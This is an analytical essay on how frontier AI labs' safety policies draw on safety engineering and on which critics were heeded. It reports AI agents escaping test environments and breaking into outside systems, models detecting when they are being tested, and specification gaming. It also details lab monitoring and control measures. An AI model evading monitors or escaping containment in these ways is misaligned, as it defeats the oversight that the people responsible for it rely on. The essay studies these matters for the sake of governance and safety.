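Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on four dangers: known kinds of weapons, new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company must explain how it chose the risks it assesses, which is easier than finding the risks it missed, but it does not have to use FMEA, STPA or any other structured method.

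Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the gap in one respect. It states "Threat modeling is sufficient" as an explicit numbered claim, which critics can then challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby would recognise this as requirements validation, one of the steps they consider hardest.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, saying its risks did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and OpenAI's own model o3, when asked, recommended reinstating persuasion at least as a subject for research. OpenAI also cut its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. Mowshowitz granted that the lower levels triggered little but thought they had helped people compare models. But OpenAI gave new prominence to the hazard of misaligned models used inside the company, which, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness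 Framework*, the old version had covered in only one frustrating sentence.

**Thresholds without probabilities.** Anthropic uses numbers to describe what a model can do, but not to estimate how likely anyone is to be hurt. For example, it will consider AI research automated if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the usual speed of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, a measure of AI development that normally grows 9-fold in a year would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), because two years of progress would happen in one. This threshold is precise enough to argue about, and Anthropic has had to revise it twice since February because it proved hard to put into practice.

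For new weapons, Anthropic also sets the minimum severity as an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The company's draft legislation, which Politico obtained in October 2026, had its own severity limits. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* gave one in its headline and reported another of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a severity, and here the only stand-in for one is the word "threaten". A severity limit alone cannot distinguish a 1 in 10 chance of killing 60 people from a 1 in a million chance.

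Anthropic has moved further from the engineers' position on a related point. In version 2.2 of its policy, published in 2025, it promised that if the required safeguards were late, it would "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The policy gave no figure for acceptable risk, but the commitment did not depend on what other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations and said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful companies pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

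This is the reasoning behind the white knight clause, and Anthropic has moved it from a loophole to the centre of the policy. But the company also added restraints. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

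OpenAI has a similar clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk does not rise.

A refinery could not justify a leak by showing that a neighbouring refinery had a worse one, as a lab does when it defends its risks by comparing itself with less careful labs. The analogy is a little unfair, because a careful lab that stops may lose its influence over how others build AI, whereas a refinery that shuts down does not make its neighbour more dangerous. But the lab making the comparison would benefit from proceeding, so it has a strong incentive to judge itself favourably.

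Anthropic defines "remaining absolute risk" as the risk left after its mitigations, which is almost exactly how engineers define residual risk. It must analyse this risk for each threat model, explain whether the benefits justify it, and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In 2023, Campos had asked labs to publish their residual risk and the method used to determine it.

Anthropic promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its models when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Rogero complained the next month that no major lab had published its own estimate, and the new policy followed two months after that. Anthropic explained that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. The company may have changed its policy because capability tests were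 no longer enough to reassure it, rather than because of the critics.

Anthropic's website describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the August report's headings rate the risk in words. According to them, hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of unprevented harm could be as high as 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the figure falls to 0.04%, so Campos's question about the word "unlikely" is still a good one.

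**Arguments for safety.** The clearest acknowledgment of safety engineering's influence is in the changelog of Anthropic's policy. In October 2024 the company revised how it judged capabilities and safeguards, and called the new process "inspired by safety case methodologies". It stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. By 2026 it had also stopped listing specific controls for future models, which it found too rigid, and instead described what a developer should have to argue. British regulators had made much the same change decades earlier, from prescribing rules to setting goals.

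The August Risk Report has the structure of a safety case, with eight main claims about misalignment, narrower claims beneath some of them, and a section on limitations. It covers models Anthropic already has, so the York engineers' complaint about starting too late would still partly apply.

OpenAI uses the engineers' term "safety case" for the documentation it wants during training, but says its safety cases may fall short of those in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This is a milder version of the reply that learned systems are different, since OpenAI treats the difference as an obstacle to meeting the standard rather than a reason to choose another.

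Google DeepMind has also kept the term "safety case". Its Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the September 2025 version, the company promised to review a safety case before externally launching a model that reaches one of these levels. It extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research. The company also said its assessments include systematic risk identification and explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. These are two of the steps that Campos had said were missing in 2023, although Google DeepMind did not define "acceptable" as a probability.

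Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers see an almost complete text, may have no financial interest in the company, and can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, so reviewers cannot refuse permission as Wilkinson's offshore regulators could.

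Under the policy, reviewers should also know about tests of dangerous capabilities and how such tests can mislead. Anthropic does not ask for experience in assuring the safety of reactors or aircraft. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which may be useful but is hardly independent.

OpenAI has given the most detail on monitoring models as they work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored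 models.

The instruction to pause when in doubt is good safety engineering because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It also addresses the late shutdown that Mylius found with STPA, though a fast agent could still finish before the pause. OpenAI designed its network controls so that one compromised program alone cannot reach the internet, much as aircraft designers ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

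### What happened to the words

Feakins and colleagues matched the labs' term "threat model" with the engineers' "hazardous event", but the labs do not use the term consistently. Anthropic uses it to mean a specific way a model might pose a threat. OpenAI's threat models also set the thresholds at which a model becomes capable enough to be a serious danger, so they combine a description of the harm with a rule for acting on it.

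The new term, "threat model", comes from computer security, where analysts begin with an attacker, so it suits malicious users and scheming models better than the language of leaks and ruptures does. But engineers can count leaks and estimate how many to expect in a year, whereas a threat model describes a series of steps, and a lab can complete one without estimating how often any step happens. The term also draws attention to deliberate harm, but nobody intended the Uber crash, in which managers rarely used their means of checking on test drivers.

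AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and Safety Integrity Levels are both numbered, with higher levels being stricter, but only a Safety Integrity Level limits how often equipment may fail. An ASL describes a set of safeguards without specifying a failure rate, so an assessor can check that the safeguards exist but not that they are good enough.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, the American government's grades of precaution for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The model suits the concern that someone will steal an AI system or release it. The company therefore borrowed from a safety-critical field, though not from the one whose engineers had criticized the labs.

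In 2023, the term ASL covered both models and safeguards. From October 2024 it meant only the safeguards, and Anthropic now uses it only for the protections on existing models. The company also borrowed from information security. Its 2024 plans for guarding model weights, for instance, followed ISO 27001, the field's standard for managing risks.

### Scores out of a hundred

SaferAI, which Campos founded, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025. Campos and other SaferAI researchers based the criteria on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to do so.

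The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on risk, named the capabilities at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. Campos had listed similar failings two years earlier.

That agreement carries less weight because a critic who helps write the criteria is likely to find the faults they already had in mind. The percentages also depend on how much each criterion counts. Scores would depend on how well a lab writes its policy too, so a lab that does careful work without describing it would score badly. Still, anyone can check a published framework against published criteria, but they can't check the general charge that labs ignore safety engineering in the same way. No lab appears to have published a detailed reply. The grading also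 predates Anthropic's Risk Reports, which would probably improve the company's marks for analysing risk but not for setting a limit.

### Official reports on system safety

Dobbe pointed out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which experts wrote to inform governments about AI risk, left system safety out of its executive summary. A minister who read only the summary would not have learned that the discipline could help manage that risk.

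The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closer to the engineers' position. It says that system safety audits remain uncommon, which treats them as something developers ought to be doing. The first document reviewed evidence while the Consensus set research priorities, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. "Uncommon" is not a count, but it fits the lab policies, in which outsiders mostly review a company's tests or written reasoning rather than the whole arrangement of models, staff and managers.

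### From promises to duties

Lab leaders now ask for some of the regulation that safety engineers consider standard. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory tests and audits and the power to block a release. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

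That last provision addresses an old weakness of safety cases. The military, for example, had paid contractors for the reassuring paperwork on the Nimrod aircraft. But Amodei's aeroplane comparison leaves out part of the aviation method, because he would test the model in isolation and the aviation authority does not certify software that way.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports them in more detail. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could stop even internal training. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The other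 two principles would slow AI's self-improvement and the pace of the whole industry.

The first principle would move assessment to the start of training, as the York engineers wanted. Embedded evaluators could also see things that no published document contains, such as whether complaints reach anyone with the power to act. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators. Amodei still gives no figure for tolerable risk, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

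Amodei also warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that failed to do so would be enough to endanger the public. In 2023, Christiano had made a similar point about voluntary policies.

Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who checked only whether a company followed its framework could approve one that missed the main hazard. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review, which covers whether it followed its own procedures but not whether they made anything safer.

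The law also affects what companies write. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, but it still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from its policy. Critics therefore have to read at least two documents to know what a lab has promised.

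### When a policy changed a decision

A lab better shows that it takes risk assessment seriously when it gives something up as a result. Anthropic's first year under its policy is a modest test of this. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. One set of tests was not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required.

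Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models much less safe. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work, and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement because nobody could measure the margin confidently. Both reasons are plausible, and few companies publish a list of their own lapses, but an engineer would notice that Anthropic changed the standard where its practice had fallen short.

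In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its models were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs suggested that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. A capability threshold written years before had therefore helped to stop work, as the defenders of such policies had hoped. But the breach also exposed the kind of gap that a hazard analysis is supposed to find beforehand. OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run and test in which models used tools, and it extended the monitoring only after the breach.

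No incident prompted Anthropic to act, according to Amodei. The company delayed training its next model from November until January to improve security and alignment, and now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving later ones. Amodei suggests the law might require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

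These decisions required real sacrifices, but the companies do not attribute them to safety engineers. OpenAI cites the breach, Astra's abilities and the speed of its own research. Anthropic says it wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Campos, Rogero and the engineers may have influenced people at both companies, as some of the vocabulary suggests, but a lab whose models had just taken part in a break-in had reason to slow down even without ISO 31000.

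Staffing is harder to judge from outside than written policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, the month before it announced the training pause. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the Preparedness Framework, because its text would be the same either way.

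## Which signals of credibility decided the reception

Companies seldom record whose advice they followed, so their policies can't explain why some critics were listened to and others weren't. It may help to compare what readers could see of each critic. Few ML researchers or safety engineers can check technical claims from the other field, such as how a reactor's protection system behaves or what training does to a neural network. Both groups therefore rely on credibility signals, which are features of a speaker or text, such as an employer's name or a colleague's recommendation, that people use to decide whether to trust claims they can't check.

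### How novices judge experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can listen to them argue and notice who answers objections, count the other experts on each side, and see how people who assess experts rate the two, for example by awarding degrees. The novice can also ask what each expert stands to gain and check how often each has been right before.

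Goldman warned that extra experts add nothing if they only repeat the first one. A track record is more useful, because a prediction that takes expertise to make can be easy to check. Only an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse decades ahead, for example, but anyone can see whether it happens. Safety engineers have such a record in aviation, but they, like everyone else, have hardly any in frontier AI.

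In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne wrote about experts who judge another field's questions without its evidence or skills. Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne noted that some questions belong to several fields at once. The danger of a frontier model is probably one of them, because it depends on both what a network might do and how organisations fail. Almost everyone who discusses it therefore trespasses somewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby did when they argued that current technology was far from real intelligence, and Buck Shlegeris did when he explained why aeroplanes are hard to make safe.

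In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished the ability to do a field's work from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it fluently with the people who do. An outsider can acquire interactional expertise. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same written questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

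A safety engineer doesn't have to train models to criticise a lab well, but should be able to discuss training with people who do. Likewise, an ML researcher who rejects hazard analysis should be able to describe it in a way an aircraft engineer would accept.

### Eight critiques compared

The critics in the table include David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety team in October 2026 and called for safeguards like those at nuclear plants. Another is a systems safety engineer who asked on the Effective Altruism Forum that year why the profession was not "in the room".

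| Speaker | Standing in ML | Venue | Limits stated | Agrees on catastrophic risk | Usable product | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Leveson (2011, reviewed 2020) | Outsider, recommended by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI | Book, then Rohin Shah's newsletter | AI is not its subject | Not discussed | STPA and a theory of accidents | A warm review that doubted its use for alignment |
| Heidy Khlaaf at OpenAI (2022) | Worked inside a lab | Paper with OpenAI colleagues | Effect of each control unknown | Listed weapons among the hazards | A hazard table for Codex | OpenAI published a short version but did not keep the method in its later policy |
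| Simeon Campos (2023) | Known among AI safety researchers | Web forum | Had studied dangerous industries for months | Yes | A comparison with ISO 31000 | Detailed replies from defenders of the labs' policies |
| Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) | "Outsiders" who use AI | UK AI Safety Institute conference | Not AI researchers, and foundation models are hard to assess | Thought it got too much attention | Eight steps and a method for assurance cases | Other critics cited their work, but no known reply from a lab |
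| Khlaaf with Myers West (2025) | Former OpenAI worker at a critical institute | Policy paper | Labs' motives uncertain | Called it speculative | Thresholds from nuclear power | No known reply from a lab |
| Joe Rogero (2025) | Writes for an AI risk organisation | MIRI's website | Older methods mostly fail for superintelligence | Yes | A comparison of accepted risks | No known reply from a lab |
| Systems safety engineer (2026) | Works on autonomous machines | Effective Altruism Forum | A practitioner, not an academic | Yes | A list of practices | A score of 4 and no comments |
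| David Robinson (2026) | Three and a half years at OpenAI, not as a programmer | *The Atlantic* | AI companies don't know how to do this | Yes | Two broad proposals | International coverage and a general reply from OpenAI |

"No known reply" is weak evidence that nobody listened. A lab employee could have read Rogero's essay, agreed with it and changed something without telling anyone. The responses are also of different kinds, since newspaper coverage can make a critic famous without affecting how anyone trains a model.

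### Who introduced the critic

Leveson's book had the advantage of being recommended by people in its readers' own field, and two readers relied on those recommendations to decide that an outsider was worth reading. Shah read it on Achiam's recommendation and reviewed it for other alignment researchers. Another reader picked it up after taking an introductory course on ML safety whose teachers recommended it.

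The recommendation got people to read the book but did not make them agree with it. The reader from the course pointed out that Leveson argues STPA is better than older methods partly by quoting approving reviewers, although the oil and gas industry, which takes safety very seriously, had not really adopted it. This was a sensible use of Goldman's test. The people with the most to lose from accidents ought to want a clearly better method, though large industries can also be slow to change.

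The engineer who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum had nobody to introduce them, but had designed safety cases, attended police-led investigations of failure sites, and run experiments to establish liability in court cases. The post ended with an apology for any conventions it had broken. AI organisations had been sceptical when the engineer approached them earlier, and no forum readers commented on the post.

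The engineer knew more about alignment than readers might infer from that silence. The post described work on autonomous machines in which the engineer's team had to write requirements as if for a brilliant but stubborn child who would take every instruction literally. When a system satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose, AI researchers call it specification gaming. The engineer concluded that the two fields mostly had different words for the same failure.

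The post also blamed both sides. The engineer wrote that many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is, and that some refuse to see AI risk as a problem. AI safety researchers rightly object when those professionals assume their methods will transfer cleanly to AI, but sometimes reject everything the profession knows. The engineer asked whether the methods really don't scale, whether the profession has explained itself badly, or whether "safety" in AI still means testing capabilities.

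The engineer shared the forum's concern about existential risk, but that was not enough to start a conversation. The post asked a broad question and offered no worked example on a frontier model, so readers had little to dispute. Many forum posts also get no comments for mundane reasons, such as the time of day they were posted.

Campos had much less engineering experience and had never assured a reactor, yet prominent defenders of the scaling policies replied in detail and at much greater length. The post criticised the exact wording of a named policy a month after it appeared, so defenders could hardly ignore it without seeming to have no answer. The comparison suggests that, at least among AI safety researchers, criticising a specific policy in the researchers' own vocabulary counted for more than a career in safety engineering.

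### Invited outsiders and a former employee

Bloomfield and Rushby had the best professional credentials of the critics who wrote about AI, since they were among the first to propose structured safety cases. The organisers of the Berkeley conference had asked contributors how to adapt best practice from other industries, and they mapped their paper's findings to that question. Calling themselves outsiders probably did them no harm there, because the organisers had asked for outside experience.

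The government institute wanted ideas for improving frameworks, but a lab that accepted the paper would have had to do a great deal of extra work. A lab could also dismiss the paper's authors as people who do not build AI, and their later remarks about superintelligence would have made this easier. Someone who thinks they are wrong about where AI is heading may stop reading before the part about hazard analysis, where their expertise is much greater.

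Khlaaf's two papers come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same person wrote critically about AI risks first from inside a lab and then from outside. OpenAI published the first paper, on Codex. No lab appears to have answered Khlaaf's later charge that AI companies had replaced society's safety thresholds with their own.

But the papers differed in more than Khlaaf's employer. The Codex paper gave a product team problems to fix. The 2025 paper, written mostly for policymakers, accused the industry and dismissed the catastrophe that many safety researchers had joined labs to prevent. Any of these differences could explain the silence. Even being an insider in 2022 did not secure lasting adoption.

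Rogero's position was the reverse of Khlaaf's later one. Rogero accepted the warnings of catastrophe and worked for MIRI, which had made them for years, so the essay had a platform and a sympathetic readership there. The same affiliation may have hurt it elsewhere. Rogero wrote that a refinery facing such a risk would already be well past the point of halting everything. MIRI also recommends a halt, so a sceptic could easily suspect that the engineering argument had been chosen to support that conclusion.

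### An insider says the same thing

Robinson's case tests whether people listen to an insider who repeats what outsiders have already said. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) identified Robinson as the former leader of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson mentioned leading the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseeing the safety reports for twelve launches of advanced models.

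Little of the essay's argument would have surprised a safety engineer. Robinson wanted layers of redundant safeguards so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Robinson also warned that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, according to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, a report by the news agency AFP in Japan Today. Rogero had written about that danger ten months earlier. Leveson's book had explained years before how pressure to perform leads organisations to cut safety, and Robinson made the same complaint about a company rushing from one launch to the next.

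The response to Robinson's resignation essay was on a different scale. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported Robinson's criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reported that Robinson told NPR the company's culture was broken. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* also interviewed Robinson. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of the reaction, reported that one social media user called the essay the best of its kind because, in the user's view, Robinson was the first to treat safety as a subject with a large literature and established practices in related fields. Bloomfield and Rushby had treated safety this way two years earlier, and Leveson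 had written some of that literature.

The public, at least, listened to Robinson, an OpenAI insider. Josh Marshall explained part of the appeal in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He had been looking for a reliable narrator and distrusted both AI enthusiasts and the circle most worried about extinction. Robinson belonged to neither group, had joined OpenAI in 2023 with doubts similar to Marshall's, and after three years there could no longer rule out catastrophe. Marshall did wonder whether anyone can work at a company for that long without absorbing its assumptions.

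Personal trust helped too. Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the "smartest, wisest, most principled, and most pragmatic people" they know. Goldman would count this as one person's appraisal of another. It is useful to readers who trust Matias, but it mostly concerns Robinson's character, not his knowledge of reactors.

Robinson was an insider only in a limited sense. Marshall noted that Robinson was neither a data scientist nor a programmer, but someone who explained the work of technical teams to everybody else. That job almost by definition requires interactional expertise in ML, but it doesn't require experience in aviation or nuclear safety, and the essay's point was that OpenAI lacked people with that experience. Even so, a Japan Today headline called Robinson an "ex-OpenAI engineer", apparently just because Robinson had worked there.

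Some readers applied another test from Goldman's list and looked at the critics' interests. 爱范儿 quotes a demand that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This information would be worth having, but it has no bearing on whether redundant safeguards work, and it could raise or lower a critic's credibility. Critics who still hold shares are more credible because speaking out could reduce the value of those shares, while those who have sold have less to lose.

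The essay contained evidence that no outsider could have supplied. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling, Robinson could not recall meeting a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, preventing reactor meltdowns, or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. Robinson joined about a year after the Codex hazard analysis came out, so the recollection and the analysis need not conflict. The evidence is one person's memory rather than a staff survey, but Robinson had supervised the reports in which such people's work would probably have appeared.

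OpenAI's response is weaker evidence that the argument succeeded. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. These measures are consistent with Robinson's argument, but they don't include hiring anyone who has run a reactor. OpenAI also shelved the launch of its model Astra that week, but it did so because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

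### Other explanations

The quality of the arguments could explain some of the specialists' responses, since Campos was precise and the forum engineer was general, but it does not explain the press coverage. Robinson proposed that AI companies borrow more from aviation and nuclear power, and that they develop a science of making models behave safely when nobody is watching before they build much stronger ones. Both proposals are reasonable, but Bloomfield and Rushby had covered the first in far more detail.

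The burden of compliance helps explain which ideas the labs accepted. A lab can run capability tests, describe its reasoning as a safety case and add monitoring while keeping control of its launch dates. A numerical risk threshold could force it to cancel a product, and a regulator with the power to refuse permission certainly could. The labs were much more likely to adopt the measures that left them in control, whoever proposed them. But they evidently become more willing to take burdensome precautions after an accident, as OpenAI did when it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in 2026.

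Political alignment probably affected the public reception more than the technical one. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) described a wave of attacks in September that accused people who warn about AI of being part of a paid campaign to promote left-wing or globalist aims, or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying these accusations, but conceded that well-funded groups also spread warnings about AI. Japan Today reported that President Trump called the criticism that AI is dangerous a "hoax".

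In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered the related charge that warnings are a trick to sell products or capture regulators. He pointed out that several company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without company ties were just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. This makes a corporate plot unlikely, but it does not show that those researchers would welcome a safety engineer, because people who agree about a danger can still disagree completely about what to do.

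The same belief could therefore help a critic with one audience and hurt them with another. Fear of extinction made Rogero welcome at MIRI. It would have made Marshall suspicious if Robinson had arrived with it in 2023 rather than developing it on the job. Khlaaf's scepticism would presumably have had the opposite effects.

The most serious rival explanation is timing. During the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. Robinson built the essay around these incidents, and AFP described them near the top of its report. Bloomfield and Rushby, Khlaaf and Myers West, and Rogero had all published before that summer, and a reporter covering them then would have had to explain a hypothetical danger. Robinson also wrote just after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and in the same week as a White House meeting where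 AI executives promised internal controls and outside analysts in place of government rules. An aircraft engineer writing that week might also have received more attention than usual.

Eight hand-picked cases are not enough to separate these explanations. The table has five features that might have affected the response (standing, venue, stated limits, agreement and product). Even if each were simply present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and eight cases cover at most a quarter of them. People also tend to remember the cases that make a good story. A better test would be to have several hundred ML specialists rate the same two-page critique, attributed to a former OpenAI employee, an aircraft safety engineer or no one, with and without a sentence accepting the risk of extinction. If ratings differed between the six versions, the argument could not explain the difference, because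 it would be the same in all of them.

### Signals that track competence

A signal can influence readers without being a good guide to who is right. Having worked at a lab is good evidence that someone has seen how it operates, so it should carry weight on questions such as who can stop a training run, but it is poor evidence that they can design a safeguard. Engineers had assessed frameworks like the one Robinson helped to write and found them seriously incomplete. That makes Robinson's change of mind more persuasive as testimony, because it reflects badly on work Robinson had led, but leading that work is weak evidence of expertise in safety engineering.

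Track record is a better signal, and the events of 2026 provide a little of it. In 2025 Mylius used STPA to identify the danger that staff would shut down a misbehaving agent too late. According to 新智元's account of Robinson's essay, a monitoring system at OpenAI raised an alarm during a training run in the summer of 2026 but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI's published procedure now gives staff 30 minutes after a serious alert.

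Leveson described a similar case from an industrial accident, in which staff took 31 minutes to respond to a gas alarm because earlier alarms had come from minor leaks. The staff told the investigators this, but the investigators reported no clear reason for the delay. An AI lab could have benefited from Leveson's interest in why sensible people respond slowly.

This counts slightly in favour of the method. An analyst who lists dozens of possible failures will sometimes be right by luck, and slow responses to alarms are common. Mylius had also blamed commercial pressure and unclear authority, but the public account does not give the cause of the delay at OpenAI. A fair score would also need to include the predictions that failed and the incidents that no analyst had listed. This would be possible if labs published incident reports.

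Agreement between critics deserves weight when they reached it independently. Bloomfield and Rushby came from software assurance and Rogero from refineries, and both found that AI labs had not established how safe their systems needed to be. Khlaaf and Myers West reached a similar conclusion but cited Bloomfield and Rushby, so their agreement is not fully independent. If Robinson's call for nuclear-style planning came from reading engineers, it adds little support for the engineering argument, but the observations from inside OpenAI do not depend on the engineers' work.

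Admitting a specific limit is a more reliable sign of credibility than a general statement of humility. Anyone can write "I am not an expert", and it doesn't show what the writer does know. Bloomfield and Rushby explained which of their eight steps a foundation model's developer cannot easily carry out, and why. To do that, they had to understand something about how companies build and use such models. Rogero likewise admitted in a note that industrial companies often resort to "motivated reasoning" to avoid shutting down a plant, which a writer trying only to make refineries look good would have left out.

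Interactional expertise may be the most practical signal to look for, because an employer can test it. A lab that wanted to hire safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power could ask candidates to explain how a model might learn to recognise that it is being tested, and have its ML researchers mark the answers. It could also ask its researchers to explain why two safeguards with low failure rates might fail together, and have the candidates mark their answers.
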